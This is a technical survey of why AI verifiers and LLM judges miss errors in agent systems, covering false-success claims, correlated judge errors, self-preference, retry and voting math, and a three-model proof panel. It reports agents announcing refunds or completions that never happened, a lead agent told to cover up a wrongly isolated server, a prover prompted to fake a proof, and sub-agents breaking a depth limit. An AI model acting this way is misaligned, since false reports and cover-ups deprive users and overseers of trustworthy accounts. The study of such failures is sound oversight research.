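An agent that announces success can mislead a judge even when the judge sees the whole record. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines a false success as a run in which the agent claims to have finished but the system's state shows that it hasn't. In a typical case, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

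On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, 616 of 1,730 failed runs (36%) were false successes. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason in writing that the action must have worked instead of checking. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also inspect the system, only 3% of failures were false successes. This may be because the customer would notice that the action had failed, but the evidence is limited to 15 cases in one domain.

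Advani then asked five language models to separate false successes from real ones and measured the results as AUROC. This is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Three of the judges scored as follows:

| Judge | Whole run | Final message removed | Task specification added |
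|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |

No judge scored above 0.640 with any prompt, including prompts with a checklist or an instruction to review the run turn by turn. Adding the specification helped a little or not at all, so missing information about the task wasn't the main problem here.

Advani attributes the judges' poor performance to their taking confident language as evidence of completion. The judges rated runs with such language as much more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, but a good judge should also respond to an admission of failure, because it is real evidence. If the final message were the main cause, removing it should also have helped more than it did. The best support comes from a preliminary test in which Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure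 in a confident style, which reversed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. Confident wording therefore seems to matter, but it explains only part of the poor performance.

A simple classifier trained on the words in each run did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge because nearly half of the runs in its test set were false successes, so even a perfect judge flagging 10% of runs would have found only about 21% of them. The classifier's published figures imply that only about 7% of the runs in its test set were false successes.

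The judges in the smartphone study did far better, with an accuracy of up to 91.2%. This is probably mostly because they saw screenshots, which show the state of the app directly, and because their test included every kind of failure. Advani's main test contained only failures that the agent had described as successes, which are the ones a verifier most needs to catch.

Some judges also lean towards acceptance in general. *SLMJury* (2026) tests small language models as judges of answers to mathematics and reasoning problems, and between 60% and 65% of the three best judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers. That share depends on how many wrong answers the test contained, so it isn't a false acceptance rate. Harada and colleagues' test, in which GPT-4o approved far more answers than a program did, is clearer evidence of leniency.

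### Errors that the verifier shares with the author

A verifier that has all the evidence and no bias towards acceptance can still miss an error, such as the fixed word list in the Wordle game, because it would have made the same mistake. In IEEE Spectrum's *AI’s Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse*, Yinghao Zhu, who studied teams of medical agents, described how a gap in one model's knowledge can lead all the agents it powers to agree confidently on a wrong answer.

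Copies of one model can behave very similarly. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their code branch.

Using a model from another company might seem to solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested that idea with judges that had to choose the better of two answers. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, they calculate an effective number of independent judges:

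n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0 the effective number is n, and with ρ = 1 it is 1. On 400 pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench, the results were:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 |

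The three strongest judges came from three different companies, yet their errors were the most closely correlated. Any two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. Each was wrong about 8% of the time, so when one judge was wrong, a second was also wrong in roughly 60% of cases. If a verifier's errors overlapped with an author's to the same extent, it would miss most of the author's mistakes despite being right 92% of the time.

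This is only a rough guide to agent teams, because choosing between two answers differs from checking a long piece of work. Wrong reference answers may also inflate the correlation. Suppose 3% of the references are wrong and three judges otherwise make independent errors 5% of the time. Each judge then appears to be right about 92% of the time, and the wrong references alone produce a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong references made little difference to their estimate for a group of weaker judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that a few wrong references barely change it.

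Other work also suggests that automatic judges make correlated errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human answer on 38, 8 and 4 items in three sets of questions about what one sentence implies about another. Even one such item would have been unlikely if their errors had been independent, but difficult items could also produce this pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a cheaper kind of automatic judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

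A much weaker model makes different mistakes from a stronger one. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of a frontier model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so a developer who uses one as the verifier gets fewer shared errors but more errors overall.

### A preference for its own answer

A verifier may also be biased towards its own work. In an extreme example from the MAST collection, the painter problem, an agent reviewed the correct answer and still kept its own wrong one.

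A painter has 12 rooms to paint, each takes 7 hours, and 5 are finished. One agent correctly calculated that the remaining 7 rooms take 49 hours. It then subtracted the 35 hours already worked, although the 49 hours didn't include them, and answered 14. Another agent correctly subtracted the hours worked from the total hours: 84 − (7 × 5) = 49.

When asked to review this solution, the first agent claimed to find a calculation error. It wrote that the calculation should be 84 − 35 = 49, not 84 − (7 × 5) = 49, although the two are the same. It rated its confidence 10 out of 10 and agreed that the painter needed 49 more hours, but later gave 14 as its final answer. Cemri and colleagues labelled the run as a case of ignoring another agent's input and of incorrect verification.

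The agent had the correct answer and endorsed it, so it lacked neither information nor ability. But its prompt contained a request for feedback on the other agent's reasoning and no instruction to reconcile the two answers. The request for criticism may also have led it to invent a fault. A single trace isn't enough to determine how much the missing instruction, the request for criticism, and any attachment to the answer it had already written each contributed.

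Researchers in 2023 and 2024 described the main biases of language model judges, which preferred longer answers, were influenced by the order in which two answers appeared, and favoured their own output. Panickssery and colleagues linked this self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing, while Wataoka and colleagues linked it to models' preference for text they find predictable.

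*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested both explanations with judges that marked answers against a list of criteria. Its measure is a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges favour their own output. Among the most predictable texts, where familiarity was similar, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming problems but only 1.03 on health questions. On programming problems, it rose to 1.88 for outputs the judge recognised as its own. Familiarity therefore doesn't fully explain the bias, at least for code. Recognition may not be the cause either, because the outputs a model recognises could differ from its other outputs in ways that also affect the verdict.

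Labels can have a similar effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling judges whether an answer is their own or someone else's biases them. Messages between agents usually name the sender, so a verifier often receives such a label even when it doesn't need one.

### Faults that nobody acts on

A wrong result can go through even when a verifier finds the fault. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes a simulated security incident in which an analyst told the team's lead that the wrong server had been isolated, and used its own logs to identify the right one. The lead had private instructions to cover up what had happened and refused to change anything. The analyst mentioned the conflict in its report, but the report's field for the isolated server still contained the wrong one.

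The analyst could object but could not isolate a server itself. In a software release task, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the release engineer shipped the code anyway. Better judgement would not have helped in either case. For a rejection to stop a release, the program that publishes the code must require an approval before it runs.

Other agents had the authority but didn't use it well. An escrow agent, which held a buyer's 428 dollars until delivery, noticed that the buyer and the seller had given different tracking numbers. Its rules called for a refund if the parcel's destination didn't match the order. The seller said the destination matched, although the seller's own record contained a different postcode. Despite the contradiction it had already found, the agent believed the seller and kept the money on hold.

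In some negotiations, agents recorded all the facts that contradicted a claim or an offer but did not draw the conclusion from them. For example, a seller's agent accepted the first offer although its own files listed a term that would have brought its principal more. From the outside, this looks the same as failing to notice the facts, but it needs a different repair because the agent already has enough evidence. Adding a required field such as "Does anything in the record contradict this claim?" might help, although nobody in the study tested this.

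### The danger of a more suspicious verifier

Most of these causes make a verifier too likely to accept results. Telling it to be stricter can counter this, but also makes it more likely to reject correct work. How much correct work it rejects for each additional error it catches depends on how well it distinguishes correct results from wrong ones.

A stricter threshold can't make up for a judge whose scores differ little between false and real successes. Advani's best judge has an AUROC of 0.64. If its scores for the two groups form bell curves of equal width, rejecting 90% of the false successes would also mean rejecting about 78% of the real ones. Under the same assumption, the word-based classifier, with an AUROC of 0.83, would have to reject about 47% of the real ones.

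Two experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 show both sides of the problem, though they tested ordinary agents, not verifiers. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent could have discovered the lies by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports, but nobody told it that a scout might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%.

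In the second experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that supported the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models chose correctly in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

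The scout task requires an agent to distrust a source that contradicts the others, while the group decision requires it to take a single dissenter seriously. Anthropic concludes that simply adjusting how much agents trust one another would improve one result and worsen the other. A verifier that is suspicious of every report could likewise reject the one correct report because it contradicts the rest.

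Some of the group failures may have had nothing to do with trust, because agents can't believe or doubt private facts that another agent never shares. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so the trade-off between trusting too much and trusting too little isn't fixed. A model that is better at deciding whom to believe can make both mistakes less often.

Wang and colleagues found that, when judging agent work, one language model was mainly too permissive and another mainly too conservative. They kept overly strict conditions out of their judge's prompt because these tend to make a judge overlook real successes. An instruction to "be strict" could improve one verifier and make another worse, so a developer has to measure both false acceptances and false rejections for the model in use.

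Judges are especially likely to reject correct work that looks unusual. In *SLMJury*, the judges rejected some correct competition mathematics solutions that used uncommon notation or an unusual derivation. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the language models tended to rate work lower than human raters did, so judges can also share a tendency to be too harsh.

To reduce false acceptances, a developer should therefore first improve what the verifier is given and what it has to check. Mohammadi's judge, which was given only the request and the reply, already flagged about 45% of the clean runs in one comparison. A stricter prompt would have raised that figure without helping the judge find faults that left the reply unchanged.

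## What verifier errors do to a system's results

How far a user should trust an approved result depends on the verifier's error rates, how often the agents get the task right, and what the system does after a rejection. Simple probability is enough to work out how these combine and to test two published claims of extremely low error rates.

### One attempt and one verdict

Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one (the false acceptance rate). An attempt is correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted results that are correct is therefore

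pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 40% of attempts are correct (p = 0.4), and the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts (t = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3). Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 36 correct ones and 18 wrong ones, so 67% of the accepted results are correct. On a harder task with p = 0.1, the same verifier accepts 9 correct attempts and 27 wrong ones, so only 25% of the accepted results are correct. An accepted result is therefore less likely to be correct on a harder task, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same.

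Written as odds, the formula is simpler:

odds after acceptance = p / (1 − p) × t / f

Acceptance by this verifier triples the odds that a result is correct, from 2:3 to 2:1 on the first task and from 1:9 to 1:3 on the second. For 95% of accepted results to be correct, the odds must reach 19:1. With t still at 0.9, that requires a false acceptance rate of about 3% on the first task and about 0.5% on the second. The false acceptance rate f may also be higher on hard tasks, because their errors can be harder to spot, and this would further reduce the share of accepted results that are correct.

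A developer usually doesn't know p, but can estimate it from the overall acceptance rate a if t and f are known from earlier tests:

p = (a − f) / (t − f)

An acceptance rate of 54% gives p = 0.4, and one of 36% gives p = 0.1. This verifier would accept 30% of attempts even if all of them were wrong, so an acceptance rate near 30% suggests that the agents almost never succeed.

### Retrying until the verifier accepts

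Many systems respond to a rejection by trying again. In the first example, a single attempt delivers a correct result 36% of the time, a wrong result 18% of the time and no result 46% of the time. If the system may make up to K attempts and stops at the first acceptance, the chance that it delivers a wrong result is

(1 − p)f / a × (1 − (1 − a)^K)

where a = pt + (1 − p)f is again the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. For p = 0.4, the outcomes are:

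| Attempts allowed | Correct result | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 18% | 46% |
| 2 | 53% | 26% | 21% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| 10 | 67% | 33% | under 0.1% |

Retrying makes the system deliver a result more often, but a third of the delivered results are wrong however many attempts it makes. On the harder task, with ten attempts, the system delivers a wrong result 74% of the time and a correct one 25% of the time. Retrying leaves users worse off if they would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

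The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that p, t and f stay the same across attempts. But p may rise if the agent learns from the verifier's comments, and it may be 0 if every attempt starts from instructions that omit a constraint. If p is 0, the example verifier still accepts a wrong result within ten attempts 97% of the time.

### The limits of resampling

A popular way to get more out of cheaper, weaker models is to let them try a task many times and keep the first answer that passes a test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, this method's accuracy has a limit that more computing power can't raise. If a strong model's single attempt is correct more often than the weak model's accepted answers are, the weak model can't catch up by trying more often.

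The experiments used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. The original tests for each task served as the verifier, and a program counted as correct if it passed a much larger set of hidden tests. Most models wrote 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Several of the weaker models stayed below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

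One of the faulty programs was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The program passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers. Faulty programs that passed these tests also broke more of the prompt's style constraints, such as a required naming convention, than correct programs. A wrong result that gets past a verifier may therefore have other faults that the verifier did not check for.

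Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models do worse because they understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. That may be true, but the formula above predicts the same pattern even if f is the same for every model. The "false positive rate" that Stroebl and colleagues compare across models is the share of passing programs that are wrong, and this share rises as p falls. Showing that weaker models' wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests would require comparing f itself.

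They also found that the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones grew with the number of attempts. In the table above, the share stays at a third because the table describes a single task, whereas a benchmark contains many. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.1, and the verifier is the same as before. The system solves most of the easy tasks on the first attempt, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones. Of the results accepted on the first attempt, 75% are correct, compared with 51% of those accepted on the second and 26% of those accepted on the fifth.

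Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong result does. If a correct result has value 1 and a wrong one has value −c, accepting results is worthwhile only when more than c / (1 + c) of them are correct. In the mixed example, a system should stop after two attempts if c = 1 and after one if c = 2. If c = 4, more than 80% of the accepted results must be correct, so the system shouldn't make even one attempt.

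With the cost set to 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested, even though the calculation treated computing as free. As the number of attempts increased, the share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

These models are old and the tasks are short, so the measured ceilings are weak evidence about current systems. But the argument for a ceiling applies to any model whenever f is above zero and the system has no other way to tell good answers from bad ones. If f is zero, as with a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, every accepted proof is valid and further attempts can only help.

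The experiments also had no false rejections, because a program that passed the full set of tests had by definition passed the original ones. In a simple retry loop, a false rejection mainly leads to another attempt. It can do more harm in a guided search, where the verifier ranks unfinished lines of reasoning and the system continues only the highest-ranked ones. If the verifier ranks a correct line too low, the system may abandon it permanently. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that guided searches beat plain repeated sampling with few samples but fell behind it as the number of samples grew. The pattern held for two 7-billion-parameter models, two sets of mathematics problems and two kinds of verifier, and the paper attributes it to verifiers that misrank candidates.

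### Three verifiers that must agree

A developer can also run several verifiers and accept a result only if all of them approve it. If three verifiers make independent errors, a correct attempt passes with probability t³ and a wrong one with probability f³. In the example, these are 0.9³ = 0.73 and 0.3³ = 0.027. Now 95% of the accepted results are correct, but the verifiers reject 27% of the correct attempts.

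This gain depends on independence. If the three verifiers always make the same errors, the second and third add nothing and the share stays at 67%. For cases in between, suppose that on a fraction ρ of the attempts all three verifiers give the same verdict, and on the rest they judge independently. The correlation between any two of them is then ρ. The table gives the results for p = 0.4:

| Rule | Correct results refused | Wrong results accepted | Accepted results that are correct |
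|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10% | 30% | 67% |
| Two of three, independent | 3% | 22% | 75% |
| All three, independent | 27% | 3% | 95% |
| All three, ρ = 0.2 | 24% | 8% | 86% |
| All three, ρ = 0.5 | 19% | 16% | 77% |

With ρ = 0.5, a little below the correlation Hossain and colleagues measured among three frontier models, more than half of the panel's gain disappears. Correlation can take other forms, so the last two rows are only a guide.

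An independent panel rejects 27% of correct results, but this matters less if the system can try again. With up to ten attempts, the system delivers a correct result 92% of the time, a wrong one 5% of the time and nothing about 3% of the time. It needs three to four attempts on average, each with up to three checks. Even with independent verifiers, only 75% of accepted results are correct on hard tasks (p = 0.1).

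### PRIME's bound on false acceptance

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, describe a system that carries out algorithms, such as sorting a list or simulating a simple computer, one step at a time. One agent does the steps, a second (the verifier) checks them against the constraints, and a third decides whether to continue, retry or go back. They claim that if the verifier misses a violation with probability β, the chance of accepting an incorrect solution after K attempts is at most β^K. For β = 0.05 and K = 5, this bound is about 3 in 10 million.

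The proof assumes that a wrong solution has to get past the verifier K times. That would be true if the system, like the panel of three above, checked one fixed answer K times independently and required every check to pass, but the system in the paper works differently.

The appendix gives the full procedure. Each round produces several answers, takes the most common one and checks it, and the system returns the first one that passes. This is a retry loop, in which every further round gives a wrong answer another chance. If the chosen answer is wrong in all five rounds, the chance that the verifier accepts one of them is

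1 − (1 − β)^K = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

This number grows with K, but the bound in the paper shrinks. The procedure also trains the agent between rounds, which may improve later answers but doesn't make the verifier better at detecting wrong ones.

The main text gives another version, which completes all K attempts, takes a vote, and then checks the winner once. A wrong winner passes that check with a probability of up to 5%. The verifier also checks intermediate steps, but with a looser threshold, and repeated checks by one model are unlikely to be independent.

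When no answer passes, both versions still return the one with the lowest violation score, so a user can receive a wrong answer that the verifier rejected. A bound on false acceptance doesn't cover these cases.

The measured results don't show an error rate near the bound either. PRIME's average accuracy was 93.8%, so about 6 in 100 answers were wrong. That figure doesn't separate answers that the verifier approved from those returned as a last resort. Raising K from 2 to 5 increased accuracy from 88.4% to 93.8%, and raising it to 10 added only 0.4 points more. As K rises from 2 to 10, the bound falls from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 10 trillion. The system may well be useful, since a single model without it averaged 26.8% accuracy, but the theorem doesn't explain that improvement.

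According to a second theorem in the paper, if eight agents are each correct 75% of the time, a majority vote is correct at least 99.6% of the time. The paper's own formula, which counts a four-to-four tie as a success, gives 97.3%. If ties don't count as successes, the figure is 88.6%.

### The Six Sigma Agent's error rate

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) also relies on voting. The title refers to a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system, developed at the company Lyzr, splits a job into small steps and has several cheap models carry out each one. It groups answers with similar meanings and picks one from the largest group. It starts with five answers per step and can collect up to 13 when the vote is close.

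If each answer is wrong with probability e and errors are independent, the chance that at least half of n answers are wrong is

Σ C(n, k) eᵏ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = ⌈n/2⌉ to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With e = 0.05 and five answers, the result is about 0.12%. The formula is a standard one and the improvement is real if the assumption holds. The paper needs errors to be independent across calls, and also assumes that models which err don't tend to give the same wrong answer.

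Patel and colleagues measured how far their models depart from independence. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for repeated calls to one model, 0.18 when they varied its sampling temperature (which controls how random its answers are), and about 0.08 across models from different companies. They also prove a bound for correlated errors:

error ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error with independent votes) + ρe

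The second term doesn't contain n, so adding votes can't reduce it. With ρ = 0.08 and e = 0.05, it equals 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million:

| Answers per step | Published errors per million | Formula with independent errors | Bound with ρ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,158 | 5,065 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 | 4,031 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4,001 |

The paper's own theorem and measurement therefore guarantee only an upper bound on the error rate that is over a thousand times higher than the published rate. The true rate may be lower than this bound, depending on how the errors are correlated. To guarantee 3.4 errors per million with 13 answers, ρ must be below about 0.00005.

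The paper nevertheless concludes that the system tolerates a correlation of up to 0.99. This figure comes from an algebra mistake, because the paper's formula for the highest tolerable ρ gives 1 − ρ instead. The example that follows uses 11 answers, which misses the target at e = 0.05 even if errors are fully independent.

According to an appendix, the published error rates also come directly from the formula for independent votes, not from counts of observed errors, although the figures for 9 and 13 answers don't match the formula. The paper reports tests on financial documents, customer support and contracts, but doesn't give the number of trials. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3.4 per million, a test would need almost 900,000 steps without an error.

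The formula for 13 answers applies only if every step gets 13 answers, but the system asks for more than five only when the first five disagree enough. The written procedure accepts an answer when three of the five match, so three matching wrong answers would settle the vote. Even if a three-to-two split led to more votes, the system would still accept four or five matching wrong answers. If wrong answers always match, as the formula assumes in the worst case, those cases alone would produce about 30 errors per million.

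In actual runs, the first five answers were contested in about 11% of steps. If errors were independent and occurred 5% of the time, a split of three to two or closer would occur in only about 2% of steps. The difference may arise because the system sometimes treats correct answers with different wording as disagreement. Errors may also cluster on difficult steps, in which case the formula underestimates how often most of the models are wrong on the same step.

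Voting could still be worth using at an error rate of 0.4%. A model with a 5% chance of error on each step would complete a 100-step job correctly less than 1% of the time, if errors on different steps are independent. At 0.4% per step, the figure rises to 67%. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the models share. A constraint lost in a handoff causes this kind of error, so 13 hotel agents that never received the Lisbon trip's cancellation rule could vote unanimously for a non-refundable room.

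## Reviewer agents, review loops and panels of verifiers

Shared errors limit voting and every other design in which one language model judges another's work. Such judges are still useful because they can give an opinion on almost any result, even one for which nobody has written a test. Developers can ask one reviewer, send rejected work back until the reviewer approves it, collect verdicts from a panel, let agents debate, or train a reviewer together with the agent it reviews.

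### The review loop in ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev, testing them on 32 requests for small programs and on the HumanEval programming tasks. One was the clearer role prompts described earlier. The other replaced the original single pass through the stages with the loop in which a program goes back for revision until the chief technology officer (CTO) agent approves it or the loop reaches its limit.

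| ChatDev version | Small programs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% (8 of 32) | 89.6% |
| Clearer roles | 34.4% (11 of 32) | 90.3% |
| Review loop | 40.6% (13 of 32) | 91.5% |

The gains on the small programs are three tasks and five tasks. Suppose the loop rescued these tasks and lost none. If it made no real difference, five changes would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time, and three would do so 25% of the time. The table of results gives one success rate per version, without the spread across repeated runs, so chance could explain either gain. On HumanEval, the improvement is about three of 164 tasks.

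It is also unclear why the loop helped. The main text of the MAST paper attributes the gain of 15.6 percentage points to a step that verifies the program against the task's high-level goal. The appendix reports the same gain but describes a change of topology, meaning a change in how agents pass work to each other. The two accounts would agree if the CTO agent compared each program with the user's goal. But the only revised CTO prompt in the appendix is the one for the clearer roles, and it assigns the CTO technical strategy. The loop may therefore have helped simply by giving the programmer more attempts. Running the same number of extra rounds without the CTO's verdict would test this.

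The clearer roles raise a similar question, because the new prompts changed several things at once and three extra tasks can't show which change mattered.

The runs with open models suggest that dedicated review stages help when the model is able to review. ChatDev has separate stages for review and testing, while MetaGPT relies more on written procedures. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the annotating model found 28 cases of incomplete or incorrect verification in 100 ChatDev runs and 83 in 100 MetaGPT runs. With CodeLlama-7b, which is much weaker and apparently wasn't able to review, the counts were 136 for ChatDev and 111 for MetaGPT.

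### A verification prompt or a separate verifier

Cemri and colleagues ran a larger experiment on AG2, testing three versions of the system six times each on 200 problems from GSM-Plus, the set of altered school mathematics problems. In the original version, an assistant that can run Python code solves the problem in conversation with a second agent. The second version added an instruction to the prompt for the assistant to verify its solution step by step before answering. The third replaced the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

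| AG2 version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Prompt with a verification section | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Separate solver, coder and verifier | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The longer prompt helped with both models. The separate verifier helped with GPT-4o (p = 0.03), but its gain with GPT-4 was small and could be chance (p = 0.4). If Cemri and colleagues compared the six runs in pairs, 0.03 is about the lowest p-value a two-sided Wilcoxon test can give, and it means the version with the verifier did better in all six pairs. So the improvement with GPT-4o is probably real, but asking a single agent to check itself worked at least as well as adding a verifier.

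Self-checking may not explain all of the improvement, because the new prompt also added a rule to return "None" when a problem lacks necessary data. In one published trace, the assistant correctly explained that a problem couldn't be solved with the information given, but the other agent kept telling it to continue. The new rule would have let the assistant stop there. The verifier's prompt contains a similar rule, yet the team improved very little with GPT-4. Either the rule has little effect, or losses elsewhere offset its benefit.

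The solver and coder were also less independent than their prompts required, because both wrote in the same conversation. In the published example, the solver calculates that a girl must mow the lawn 17 times to afford a jacket and two pairs of shoes. The coder then writes a program and, before it is run, predicts that it will output 17 and confirm the solver's answer. That answer is correct, but if the solver had misread the problem, the coder could easily have written the same misreading into the program, and the verifier would have received two matching wrong answers. Hiding the first solution until the second is finished would avoid this without extra computation.

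Cemri and colleagues also counted failure labels before and after the changes. In both systems, the new topology reduced failures more than the new prompts did. On AG2, however, the new prompt gave higher accuracy than the new topology with both models, though only barely with GPT-4o. Choosing between the two AG2 designs by failure count would therefore have led a developer to the less accurate one.

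### Three verifiers that had to agree on a proof

A panel of verifiers can fail for reasons unrelated to its judgement. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof on an open problem in coding theory. Two parties exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the problem is to find what fraction the adversary can erase before the receiver can no longer recover the message. Mathematicians know that the answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3. Much of the relevant mathematics hasn't been written in a form that a proof-checking program can read, so language models had to judge the attempts.

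The system worked as follows:

1. A prover agent wrote an attempt, with help from sub-agents and a shared library of earlier results.
2. A coordinator decided only whether the attempt claimed to be a complete proof.
3. If it did, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed it, and the system accepted it only if all three approved.
4. Another agent extracted lemmas (small intermediate results) from the attempts and the reviews, and the system stored many of them in the library.

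If a verifier's call failed or its reply was unreadable, the system recorded "not approved". This common precaution, called failing closed, keeps a technical fault from letting unchecked work through. Requiring all three approvals is also sensible, but the two precautions together made approval nearly impossible.

Xu and colleagues ran the system three times, each time with a different model as the prover. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694 in total. Twelve attempts reached the verifiers. In ten of them, the Claude verifier returned no usable verdict, because eight of its replies could not be parsed and two calls ended in an error. No proof could have passed in those ten cases. The runs still finished normally, and the stored record looked the same as a unanimous rejection on the merits.

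Such a fault would matter even if it were less frequent. If each of three verifiers fails independently in 5% of calls, at least one fails in about 14% of events, and under these rules each of those events ends in a rejection. With a fourth verifier, this rises to about 19%. A panel that requires unanimity therefore needs a way to repeat a failed call, and a third outcome besides acceptance and rejection. Xu and colleagues suggest recording abstentions separately and reporting an error whenever a combined verdict contains one. With a count of failures per verifier, this problem would have been clear early, since every failure came from the same model.

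Another safeguard also failed without any sign of it in the output. The system was supposed to stop agents from creating sub-agents more than five levels deep. The limit held in the run with GPT as the prover, but the Claude run reached level 8 and the Gemini run reached level 108.

### Three disputed approvals

In three of the twelve events, the Gemini verifier approved a claimed solution that the GPT verifier rejected. It once called the argument "mathematically rigorous, complete", and all three times it endorsed the claim that the answer is exactly 2/3. No other verifier approved any claimed solution.

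According to Xu and colleagues, a system with only the Gemini verifier would have announced a solution three times. But it could have announced at most two in these runs, because a run stops at the first accepted proof and only two of the three runs produced attempts for the verifiers to check. Their concern still holds, because even one false announcement would be serious.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the verifiers was essential, but the evidence is only consistent with that conclusion and doesn't establish it. All three verifiers returned a verdict in only two events, so GPT alone opposed at least one of the three disputed approvals. Ten of the twelve attempts also came from the Gemini prover, so the Gemini verifier was usually judging its own model's work. A second reviewer might have helped because it was a different model, because it hadn't written the proof, or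 because it gave a second opinion. They acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations without having one model review the same attempt several times.

The dispute doesn't justify the unanimity rule either, because a majority of three would also have blocked a lone approval. But if one verifier abstains and the other two disagree, the vote is tied, so the developer has to decide in advance how to handle a tie. For a claim this important, the sensible choice is to hold the result for human review.

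No expert ruled on the three disputed proofs, so it isn't certain that GPT was right to reject them. The study also covers only one problem and twelve events, too few to estimate how often any of these verifiers errs. Its strongest finding is that the combined rules made approval impossible, which follows from the rules themselves and so doesn't depend on the size of the sample.

### When criticism becomes evidence

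Reviews of attempts that the panel had rejected also produced 24 of the 93 lemmas added to this system's library during the runs. The other 69 came from proof attempts.

A review often establishes something to show that a proof is wrong. The stored lemma "Balancing p with ½ − ⅛p gives p = 4/9, not 5/8" corrected a calculation in a failed argument when it appeared in the review, but in the library it looked like an established result about the open problem. Other stored lemmas were true but useless, such as one stating that a number between 3/5 and 4/5 exceeds 3/5.

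The extracting agent took little from bad proofs. Eight attempts in the library came from a test in which the prompt told the prover to invent an argument and claim success. The agent took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of these, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt. Its rule was to keep only what the source both states and proves, which works for proofs. A correction in a review also meets that standard, but its meaning depends on the argument it refutes, and the agent discarded that context.

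Lemmas from reviews reached later provers through the library that the runs shared. Of the library's 1,469 answers, 174 (11.8%) cited at least one such lemma. Nearly all of those answers went to the GPT prover, so it received criticism of other provers' work even though none of its own attempts reached the verifiers.

None of this shows that the 24 lemmas did any harm. They were counted by their source, not because they were wrong, and the 69 lemmas from proof attempts were unverified too. Xu and colleagues describe every review as a refutation, but three of the 36 were approvals and ten contained only a failure message. Some of the 24 may therefore repeat a claim that Gemini had accepted, which could be worse than a misplaced correction. To measure harm, Xu and colleagues would have to rerun the search without the 24 lemmas and compare the results.

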